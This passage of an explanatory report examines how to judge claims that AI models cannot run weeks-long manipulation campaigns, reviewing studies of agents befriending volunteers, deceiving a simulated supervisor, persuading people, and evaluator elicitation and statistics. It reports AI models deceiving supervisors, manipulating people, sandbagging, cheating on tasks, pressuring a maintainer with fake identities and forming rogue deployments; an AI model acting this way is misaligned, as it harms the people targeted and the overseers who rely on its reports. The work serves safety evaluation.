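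The result doesn't extend to goals and plans that a model chooses for itself. The researchers picked the goal, wrote each day's agenda and decided when to make the request. This setup reasonably imitates a scammer using a model as a tool, but a misaligned model would have to do all of this itself.

Seven days is also short. At 15 minutes a day, the minimum contact with each partner was 1 hour 45 minutes. A five-week campaign gives the agent more promises to remember and more chances to omit them from its summaries, but also more time to build trust.

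These targets were also not wary. They had agreed to make friends with strangers and were paid only after seven active days and a final survey, so they had a reason to keep talking that an ordinary target lacks. Some briefly suspected the agent, but nearly all of those decided it was human. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, which could explain why people felt sure but not why they were right so often. The chats must have contained clues, and people might have noticed them if they had simply been warned at the start.

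The request to install a free app was minor, and it came from a partner in a university study, whom people might reasonably expect to be safe. Requests to hand over savings or widen someone's access rights are much more serious.

Criminals may not need the agent to take that last step, only to hold a victim's trust for some weeks and then hand over to a person. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, mostly people whom traffickers had forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, then passed the promising ones to senior specialists who took the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described an operation that had fully automated trust-building, and they said the main obstacle was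 that forced labour still cost less.

### Weeks of conversation with scammers

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes longer exchanges, but with a language model as the victim. Its system, Chatterbox, was built to study scammers' methods. It ran social media accounts for 37 invented people and waited for scammers to write to them.

Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact and the system engaged with 568. Conversations of at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days and 44 messages on average. The longest had 487 messages over 46 days, longer than the five-week campaign and nearly as long as the deployment. The averages leave out shorter conversations, so they don't show how often the model could keep one going.

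The scammers were more suspicious than the WhatsApp volunteers. In most conversations they asked a question that tested whether the victim was real, and in a fifth of them the scammer asked for a selfie, which the system could supply from a stock of generated images. The model also had to pursue goals such as drawing out payment details. In 37% of the conversations that moved to WhatsApp, scammers revealed useful information, such as a payment account, a link or a cryptocurrency address.

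This is still weak evidence that a model could run a campaign. Scammers want to give their victims a payment address, so getting one takes little influence. They also did most to keep the conversations going. They sent about two-thirds of the messages, and the system never tried to revive a conversation that a scammer had dropped. A model trying to win over a reluctant administrator would have to keep the conversation going itself.

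Human reviewers also helped the model. They approved the first ten exchanges with each account. After that, the system could reply by itself, but a reviewer had to check after every ten further messages from the scammer. Reviewers could choose between drafts, edit them or write their own. Chatterbox is therefore good evidence of what a model can sustain with a part-time supervisor, but weaker evidence of what it can sustain alone.

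It also produced a clear example of weak elicitation. In early trials, the model said "good morning" in the evening, discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week and ignored gaps of several days. Spokoyny and colleagues found that the model had no way of knowing the time. When they added the local time and a timestamp on each message, its references to time improved. A reader of the earlier transcripts could easily have concluded that the model couldn't keep track of a relationship over several days.

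### A simulated supervisor

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human target with a model. One model worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup. A second played its supervisor, giving feedback on up to three attempts at each task and updating scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort. Events such as lost survey data or an impatient investor put the first model under pressure. A third model then read the whole history and marked the deceptive steps.

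In this design, the working model decided whether to deceive, unlike in the WhatsApp study. Across 11 models, with 20 runs each, the share of steps marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a version of DeepSeek V3. The supervisor ended up with less trust in models that deceived more.

These results are only weak evidence that models can't deceive someone for long without losing that person's trust. The models were mostly inventing facts to get a piece of work accepted, not trying to build a relationship. The supervisor also kept the earlier documents and reassessed its trust after every attempt, which few managers do.

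Some of the apparent deception may have been incoherence. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number when it cited a document. The model replied that it had understood the requirement but kept citing incorrectly. Xu and colleagues interpreted this as an intent to misrepresent its compliance. The model could equally have lost track of the instruction and mistakenly reported that it was complying. An evaluator could test this by having the harness repeat the instruction before each attempt. If the citations were then correct, forgetting would be the better explanation.

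An auditor given the whole history of a run found 7.1% more deceptive steps than one given only the step after each event. Some were omissions that mattered only several turns later.

### What single conversations add

The largest studies with people concern single conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, an AI or a human tried to change participants' views on British policy issues in chats with a median length of 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers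 by about 7 pence.

So models are already very good at persuading people within one conversation, but this advantage came partly from length and speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a manipulation campaign, an agent posing as a colleague would lose much of this advantage because it has to write like a colleague. The WhatsApp agent, for example, kept to 10 to 30 words a message. An agent that only matched a well-prepared champion debater would still be persuasive.

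Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign to change someone's mind permanently would therefore have to keep renewing its effect, which takes coherence. A campaign to get someone to take a single action, such as approving a request for access, needs the effect to last only until they act.

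*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, defining it as influencing people by deliberately getting around or weakening their ability to reason. The paper describes the human studies behind Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. It was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and not to invent facts or deceive in another. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants then reported their views and chose whether to commit to an action and put money behind it.

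The model did change beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country. A test on British volunteers discussing policy may therefore be a poor guide to how an administrator in Bangalore would respond to a request for access. The model's use of manipulative tactics also didn't consistently predict its success, so counting such tactics in a simulated campaign measures what the model tries but not whether it would work.

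Each of these conversations could be as short as five exchanges. They require almost no memory, so a model could do well in them and still become incoherent by day nine of a longer interaction.

### Simulated targets, volunteers and the field

An evaluator planning a test of several weeks has to choose whom the agent will try to manipulate.

| | Simulated targets | Paid volunteers | Field observation |
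|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The test can cover months of simulated time, but a model decides how much the target trusts the agent | Real people with real feelings, in an artificial setting | Real stakes and real suspicion |
| Cost | Low, so hundreds of full runs are feasible | High; each volunteer in the week-long study gave at least three and a half hours | Chatterbox's model cost about $2 a day at its peak, but people had to review its messages |
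| Ethics | Nobody gets hurt, so the agent can make harmful requests | Consent, limits on distress and a full explanation afterwards | The people observed usually haven't consented |
| Main bias | The simulated target may be more or less gullible than a person | Volunteers are willing to talk and expect the study to be safe | Observers see an unrepresentative set of cases and have no control group |

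The bias of simulated targets is the hardest to correct because its direction is unknown. In the consulting simulation, the models that deceived most earned the least trust. People in the persuasion experiments were far less vigilant. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The tasks were very different, and the simulated supervisor had documents to check, but the contrast suggests that a model could fail against simulated targets because they notice lies that people would miss.

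A simulated administrator could also be too easy to fool. An evaluator can check this by running the same one-week test on volunteers and on simulated targets. If both groups give in at similar rates and for similar reasons, she has more reason to trust the simulation in later weeks, though she still won't have checked those weeks against people.

Field cases avoid artificial targets, but they are hard to count. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Attempts that succeed unnoticed go unreported, so the known cases can't provide a success rate. Deliberate field tests are rarely defensible. Chatterbox's ethics board waived consent because scammers had made the first contact, the risk to them was small and the public stood to benefit. A board seems unlikely to do the same for a test on unsuspecting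 office workers.

### Why the direct test stays short and its requests mild

The most informative test would let an agent try to influence unsuspecting people for five weeks and then ask them for something that would hurt them, but no ethics board should approve it. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, so they measure small changes in belief and behaviour and treat these as an indicator of more serious risk.

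The WhatsApp study had to meet similar limits. The board allowed the deception because telling participants beforehand would have spoiled the experiment, and because the risk was no greater than that of ordinary online messaging. The risk is hard to keep that low for long, because the aim is to make people grow attached to someone who doesn't exist, and every extra week makes the truth more painful. After only seven days, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Gressel and colleagues kept the study to a week for this reason, and they chose a harmless app because they couldn't imitate a theft.

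Other safeguards removed some of the agent's best opportunities. The researchers screened out people in severe distress, though scammers look for lonely people. They kept the conversations platonic and banned links, pictures and calls. Software searched the messages for signs of distress, a person reviewed the chats twice a day, and a serious alert would have stopped the conversation.

These are good rules, but they make a failure hard to interpret. If an evaluator repeats the study with a new model and nobody installs the app, the agent may be incapable of manipulation. But it may instead have needed three weeks to earn enough trust, tactics that the rules forbade, or the kind of person the screening excluded. A capable agent could easily fail under these conditions, so a failure is only weak evidence that the agent is incapable, and weaker still if the sample is small.

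Refusing to install a free app for a friend is only weak evidence that someone would also refuse a larger request, such as handing over their savings, because people turn down free apps for ordinary reasons, such as a full phone or no interest in productivity. About 12 of the 22 participants didn't install the agent's app, and some of them may have trusted the agent completely. The study also had no group that received the request from a stranger on the first day, so it can't show how much the week of friendship increased installs. An evaluator could include such a group and ask everyone who refused for their reasons.

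She could also raise the stakes by having volunteers play administrators in an invented company and lose part of their bonus if they gave the wrong person more access. If she told them beforehand that some colleagues might be AI agents trying to manipulate them, they could give informed consent to a longer test. But warned volunteers are harder to fool. If the agent failed with all of them, she would learn something about wary targets but much less about the unsuspecting ones a real operator would look for.

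## How much effort makes a negative result credible

An evaluator who reports that a model can't run a five-week campaign should be able to state how many times it failed and how hard she tried to make it succeed. She can use statistics to calculate how many failures she needs. The effort is harder to specify, but she can organize it into successive steps, each of which rules out an explanation for the failures other than inability.

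### A ladder of effort

| Effort | Explanation of failure it removes | Claim that continued failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Default harness | Bad luck, if she repeats the run often enough | This particular setup doesn't produce a successful campaign |
| Repaired harness, with memory and an ample budget | Bugs, lost history and runs cut short | The model is unlikely to succeed in an ordinary, well-built product |
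| Campaign-specific development by a skilled team | Prompts, tools and plans that suit other work better | An operator with similar skill, time and money is unlikely to succeed without training the model |
| Training plus sandbagging checks | Refusals, unhelpful habits and some forms of deliberate underperformance | An operator who can fine-tune the model is unlikely to succeed, and the model is less likely to be hiding the ability |
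| An independent team that tries to beat the result | Many of the first team's blind spots, and its interest in the outcome | Even people who wanted to overturn the result found no easy way to do so |

The default harness can be a poor choice even when it comes from the model's developer. In November 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own harness, but estimated less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex. The task sets weren't identical, and METR suspected that Codex suits different workflows. Still, an evaluator who had used only Codex would probably have reported less than half the time horizon the model could reach.

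Repairing the harness includes giving the agent a large enough compute budget. METR's evaluation protocol sets this budget at no less than twice the cost of the human labour a task needs. A 30-day campaign that takes a skilled person 30 hours at $50 an hour would get at least $3,000. Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt but gained only modestly beyond 5 million, which is good evidence that the budget wasn't limiting its performance.

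A team that develops prompts and tools specifically for campaigns can also tune them too closely to its practice scenarios. According to METR's guidelines, a much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. The evaluator should then try a less specialised version of the agent, since the tuning may have lowered its score on the test campaigns.

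A negative result after training is less credible for campaigns than for multiple-choice questions, because no demonstration of a five-week campaign is as simple as the ones Taylor and colleagues used.

The independent team should get the model, the first team's notes and an incentive to make the model succeed. A team that only reruns the original test checks for mistakes in execution but doesn't search for a better method. If the independent team raises the success rate from 0% to 30%, it has refuted the original claim and given readers a reason to doubt the first team's other negative results.

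Not every claim requires every level of elicitation effort. A developer worried about lone fraudsters, who can only use its chat product, may not need to train the model further for the evaluation. It should still assume that those fraudsters can download any harness that more skilled people publish.

An evaluator can also test her procedure on a model whose ability she already knows. METR recommends this and also suggests using password-locked models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be a good reference for manipulation because it persuaded nearly half of the participants in the week-long WhatsApp study to install an app. If she tests this model and concludes that it can't win anyone's trust in a week, her procedure is at fault.

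### METR's stopping rule

METR's guidelines let a team stop improving the harness once it has dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important types is enough. This exception limits the work, but it is a poor fit for an inability claim, because the score may still have plenty of room to rise if new failures keep replacing the fixed ones. Suppose a team's agent succeeds in 0, 3, 5 and then 8 of 20 practice campaigns over four weeks. The rule might allow the team to stop there, but the results wouldn't show that 8 is the model's limit. The count of types also depends on how the team groups failures, since one team's "memory failure" could be another team's five separate problems.

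METR then asks the researchers to sign two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, which means they don't expect another team to do much better. The second is that their safety margin covers what the model might do with more elicitation, scale or time. Ideally, METR would have someone check the first later by asking another team to improve the result, and the second by comparing the projections with what agents go on to achieve.

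A team could truthfully sign the declaration about easy gains after trying one harness for an afternoon, so the declaration is informative only alongside a record of the hours spent, the changes tried and how much each one helped. An outside team also needs to know what the developer knows about eliciting the model's capabilities. For Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR relied on these statements without verifying them.

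Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make such declarations part of regulation. They want developers to list adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind a safety case, justify it, and submit the justification to outside experts. They think justifying the assumption may be feasible for misuse, because a developer can give evaluators much more access than it gives the public. For example, evaluators might fine-tune a version without safety training, while customers get only a monitored interface. For a model acting by itself, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done so.

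They conclude that regulators should be able to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. That seems too strict for a model that tests far below the dangerous level, since it can have a good deal of undetected ability and still be below that level. The rule is more reasonable when the model tests close to the threshold, where a modest elicitation gap would mean the model is actually above it.

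### From o1-preview to current practice

METR's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview produced a low score that couldn't support a claim of inability. That September, METR reported that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better on its autonomy and AI research tasks than the best public model it had tested, but that it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. METR had had access to the models for only about ten days. In that time, small changes to the harness produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. The models' reasoning and planning also seemed strong. By its own standard, METR hadn't finished eliciting the models' capabilities, so it was right to report the score without treating it as their limit.

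The Codex-Max evaluation in 2025 lasted two weeks, less than half the length of a five-week campaign. Most of that time didn't go into the main result. Eight days in, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model it was testing. It collected its main results after that warning and published a week later.

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR considerably more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. These materials help with refusals and poor harnesses, but they couldn't prevent the cheating that spoiled the time-horizon estimate, because better access can't fix tasks that no longer measure the model properly.

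METR has also begun to assess whole companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release a model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. Evaluators of manipulation would benefit from the same kind of access, because they need to know which messages, documents and permissions an internal model has.

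The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A second exercise covers August to October 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which also lists a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

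### How many failures are enough

If each campaign succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent campaigns all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper bound on *p* at confidence level *c* is

upper bound = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1 ÷ *n*).

A study with 22 participants and no successes puts the success rate below 12.7% at 95% confidence. That provides little reassurance against an operator with 500 targets, who would have more than 60 victims at a 12.7% success rate.

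Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a much stricter standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. The number of failures needed rises steeply as the bound gets lower:

| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed for 95% confidence | Failures needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Running 4,603 campaigns on people would be close to impossible. If each volunteer chatted for 15 minutes a day for 35 days, the total would be about 40,000 hours. Dassanayake and colleagues also apply the standard to each task in a test suite, so ten kinds of campaign would need ten times as many runs. To be 99% confident about all ten at once, a cautious evaluator would need 6,905 failed runs of each kind.

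A fairly safe model could also miss this standard by chance. If its true success rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,603 campaigns without a success. After one success, the evaluator would need about 6,600 campaigns in total to support the same claim.

Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. An operator with 500 independent targets would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Dassanayake and colleagues also give the example of a limit of one in a million per year on the chance that a model steals its own weights. If the model made just one attempt a year, establishing that limit by testing alone would take about 4.6 million failures. A developer with such a low tolerance therefore needs other support, such as a control argument, an argument that monitoring and other safeguards would stop the campaign even if the model could run it.

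These calculations assume independent campaigns. An evaluator who wants thousands of runs will probably simulate the targets and reuse her scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. A standard approximation for groups of *m* runs with correlation ρ is

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 46 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 4,600 runs carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The 99% bound is then about 5% instead of 0.1%. Adding new scenarios, personas and targets therefore lowers the bound much more than adding runs of the existing ones.

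An evaluator also has to decide in advance when to stop. METR's protocol lets evaluators repeat their tasks until the confidence interval falls below the threshold, but requires a correction for early stopping. Without one, an evaluator who needs 299 failures in a row could discard every batch that contained a success and start again. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of failing all 299 attempts in a batch, but after 14 batches there is about an even chance that it will have done so at least once.

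### Why more runs can't repair weak elicitation

The bound applies to one model in one setup. More runs make it tighter, but they don't shrink the elicitation gap.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly extra runs stop helping. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that the model can run the campaign. A capable model would succeed in 20% of campaigns with good elicitation, but some defect in her setup might make it fail every time. This is the chance that the model is capable after all its campaigns have failed:

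| Chance that the setup hides the ability | After 22 failures | After 4,603 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

The extra 4,581 campaigns make hardly any difference. Reducing the chance of a hidden defect from 30% to 5% cuts the remaining doubt by more than three-quarters, even with only 22 campaigns. The evaluator should spend most of her money on climbing the ladder to the strongest setup she can find, then run enough campaigns in that setup to rule out the success rate she is concerned about. Large samples are useful at that stage because 22 campaigns would usually include no successes from a model that succeeds once in 200.

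### How long a result lasts

A safety margin is the ratio between the dangerous level of ability and the measured level. If ability doubles at a steady rate across successive models, then

time until the margin runs out = doubling time × log₂(margin).

A fourfold margin lasts eight months if the doubling time is four months, and 14 months if it is seven. METR used both rates as reference trends for Codex-Max, whose result fell between them.

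OpenAI's models seem to have exceeded a fourfold margin slightly faster than that. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max in November 2025 and about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, slightly more than four times as long after seven months. Both estimates are uncertain, and they concern software, so the rate for manipulation could be quite different.

A negative result may start to go out of date before it is published. In its Codex-Max report, METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance by April 2026. It moved the starting point back 60 days because OpenAI could have had similarly capable models in internal use before the release. A 60-day head start would cut an eight-month margin to six months.

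METR made the projection deliberately aggressive by taking the 97.5th percentile of many simulated trends, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. It considered anything below 20 hours insufficient for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The forecast excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours, measured two months after the projected date, is consistent with that worst case, but the estimate is 71 hours if METR discards the attempts in which the model cheated. So it's still unclear whether the forecast held, which shows how hard it can be to check a safety margin the way METR recommends.

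The doubling formula doesn't apply to a fixed model, because progress then depends on when someone invents a better harness or training method. That progress can come in jumps, so a fourfold margin could last for years or disappear in a week. OpenAI, for example, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a different harness.

A report should therefore include both an expiry date and a list of events that would trigger a retest sooner:

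- The developer replaces or further trains the model, or finds a bug in the version tested.
- The product gains persistent memory, a scheduler, new messaging tools or wider permissions.
- Users gain access to fine-tuning or to the weights.
- Someone publishes a harness or training method that produces a large gain on other long tasks.
- Prices fall enough for an operator to afford far more attempts or drafts.
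- The model reaches many more people, or a company runs many more copies of it.
- Someone catches the model, or a similar one, in a manipulation attempt or in sandbagging.

### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to assess a fixed list of four risks for every model it covers. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists them as harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must also write scenarios of how each could happen, and a campaign of several weeks would be an obvious one to include.

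According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code calls for elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The examples include fine-tuning and scaffolding. This standard roughly corresponds to the training rung of the ladder. A recital allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk, which makes sense for a model that fails even the easiest proxy tasks.

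The code also requires signatories to assess a model fully before placing it on the market, and to test it again with lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout its life. They can define those points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the model's affordances. The lighter evaluations could reveal a sudden improvement, but they don't have to meet the code's elicitation standard, so a low score on one would be weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

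Signatories must review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or earlier if they have reason to think it no longer works. If ability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. The full assessment of each new model before it goes on the market helps, but employees may already have been using the model for some time.

The code also requires independent external evaluators, but it allows exemptions. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this step if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores. Two models with equal scores may respond very differently to a new harness or to fine-tuning, so an exemption could carry an elicitation gap over from one model to the next.

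The Commission could enforce the underlying law only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories still seem to be working out how to apply the code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce meeting about how to forecast when models will reach higher capability levels and identify manipulation scenarios.

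Companies are less consistent. OpenAI's elicitation standard is about as demanding as the code's but doesn't cover persuasion. Google DeepMind's human studies cover only single conversations, and Anthropic's helpful-only test of Claude Opus 5 addresses refusals but not necessarily sandbagging. A company's strict elicitation policy therefore doesn't show that it has applied the policy to manipulation over several weeks.

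### A checklist for judging a report

1. **Claim.** Does the report name the adversary, the deployment and the success rate it rules out? "The model can't manipulate people" is too vague to test.
2. **System.** Did the evaluators test the version that people will use, with at least as much memory and access?
3. **Task.** Did the test last for weeks, or did the evaluators extrapolate from single conversations, shops or code?
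4. **Targets.** Were the targets people or models? If they were people, did they expect to be manipulated?
5. **Harness.** How many harnesses did the team try, and did it test its best changes together?
6. **Budget.** Would more tokens, attempts or human help have raised the score?
7. **Transcripts.** Does the report explain every failure, and did someone without a stake in the result check the explanations?
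8. **Refusals and sandbagging.** Did the evaluators use a helpful-only model, train it on the task and look for deliberate underperformance?
9. **Effort.** How many hours did the team spend, what skills did it have, and was the score still rising when it stopped?
10. **Known successes.** Did the same procedure find the ability in a model or person known to have it?
11. **Attestation.** Do the evaluators declare that they know of no easy large gain? Did the developer share its best techniques with them?
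12. **Challenge.** Did an independent team try to beat the result, and could it publish without the developer's approval?
13. **Numbers.** How many independent campaigns failed, and what upper bound follows? Did the evaluators fix the stopping point in advance?
14. **Margin.** How far is the best measured performance from the dangerous level, and does the estimate allow for better harnesses and training?
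15. **Expiry.** When does the claim lapse, and which changes would trigger a retest before then?

A "no" on the system tested (item 2) is enough to reject a claim that the deployed product can't do the task. A large number of failed runs (item 13) adds very little credibility without good answers on harness, budget and effort (items 5, 6 and 9).
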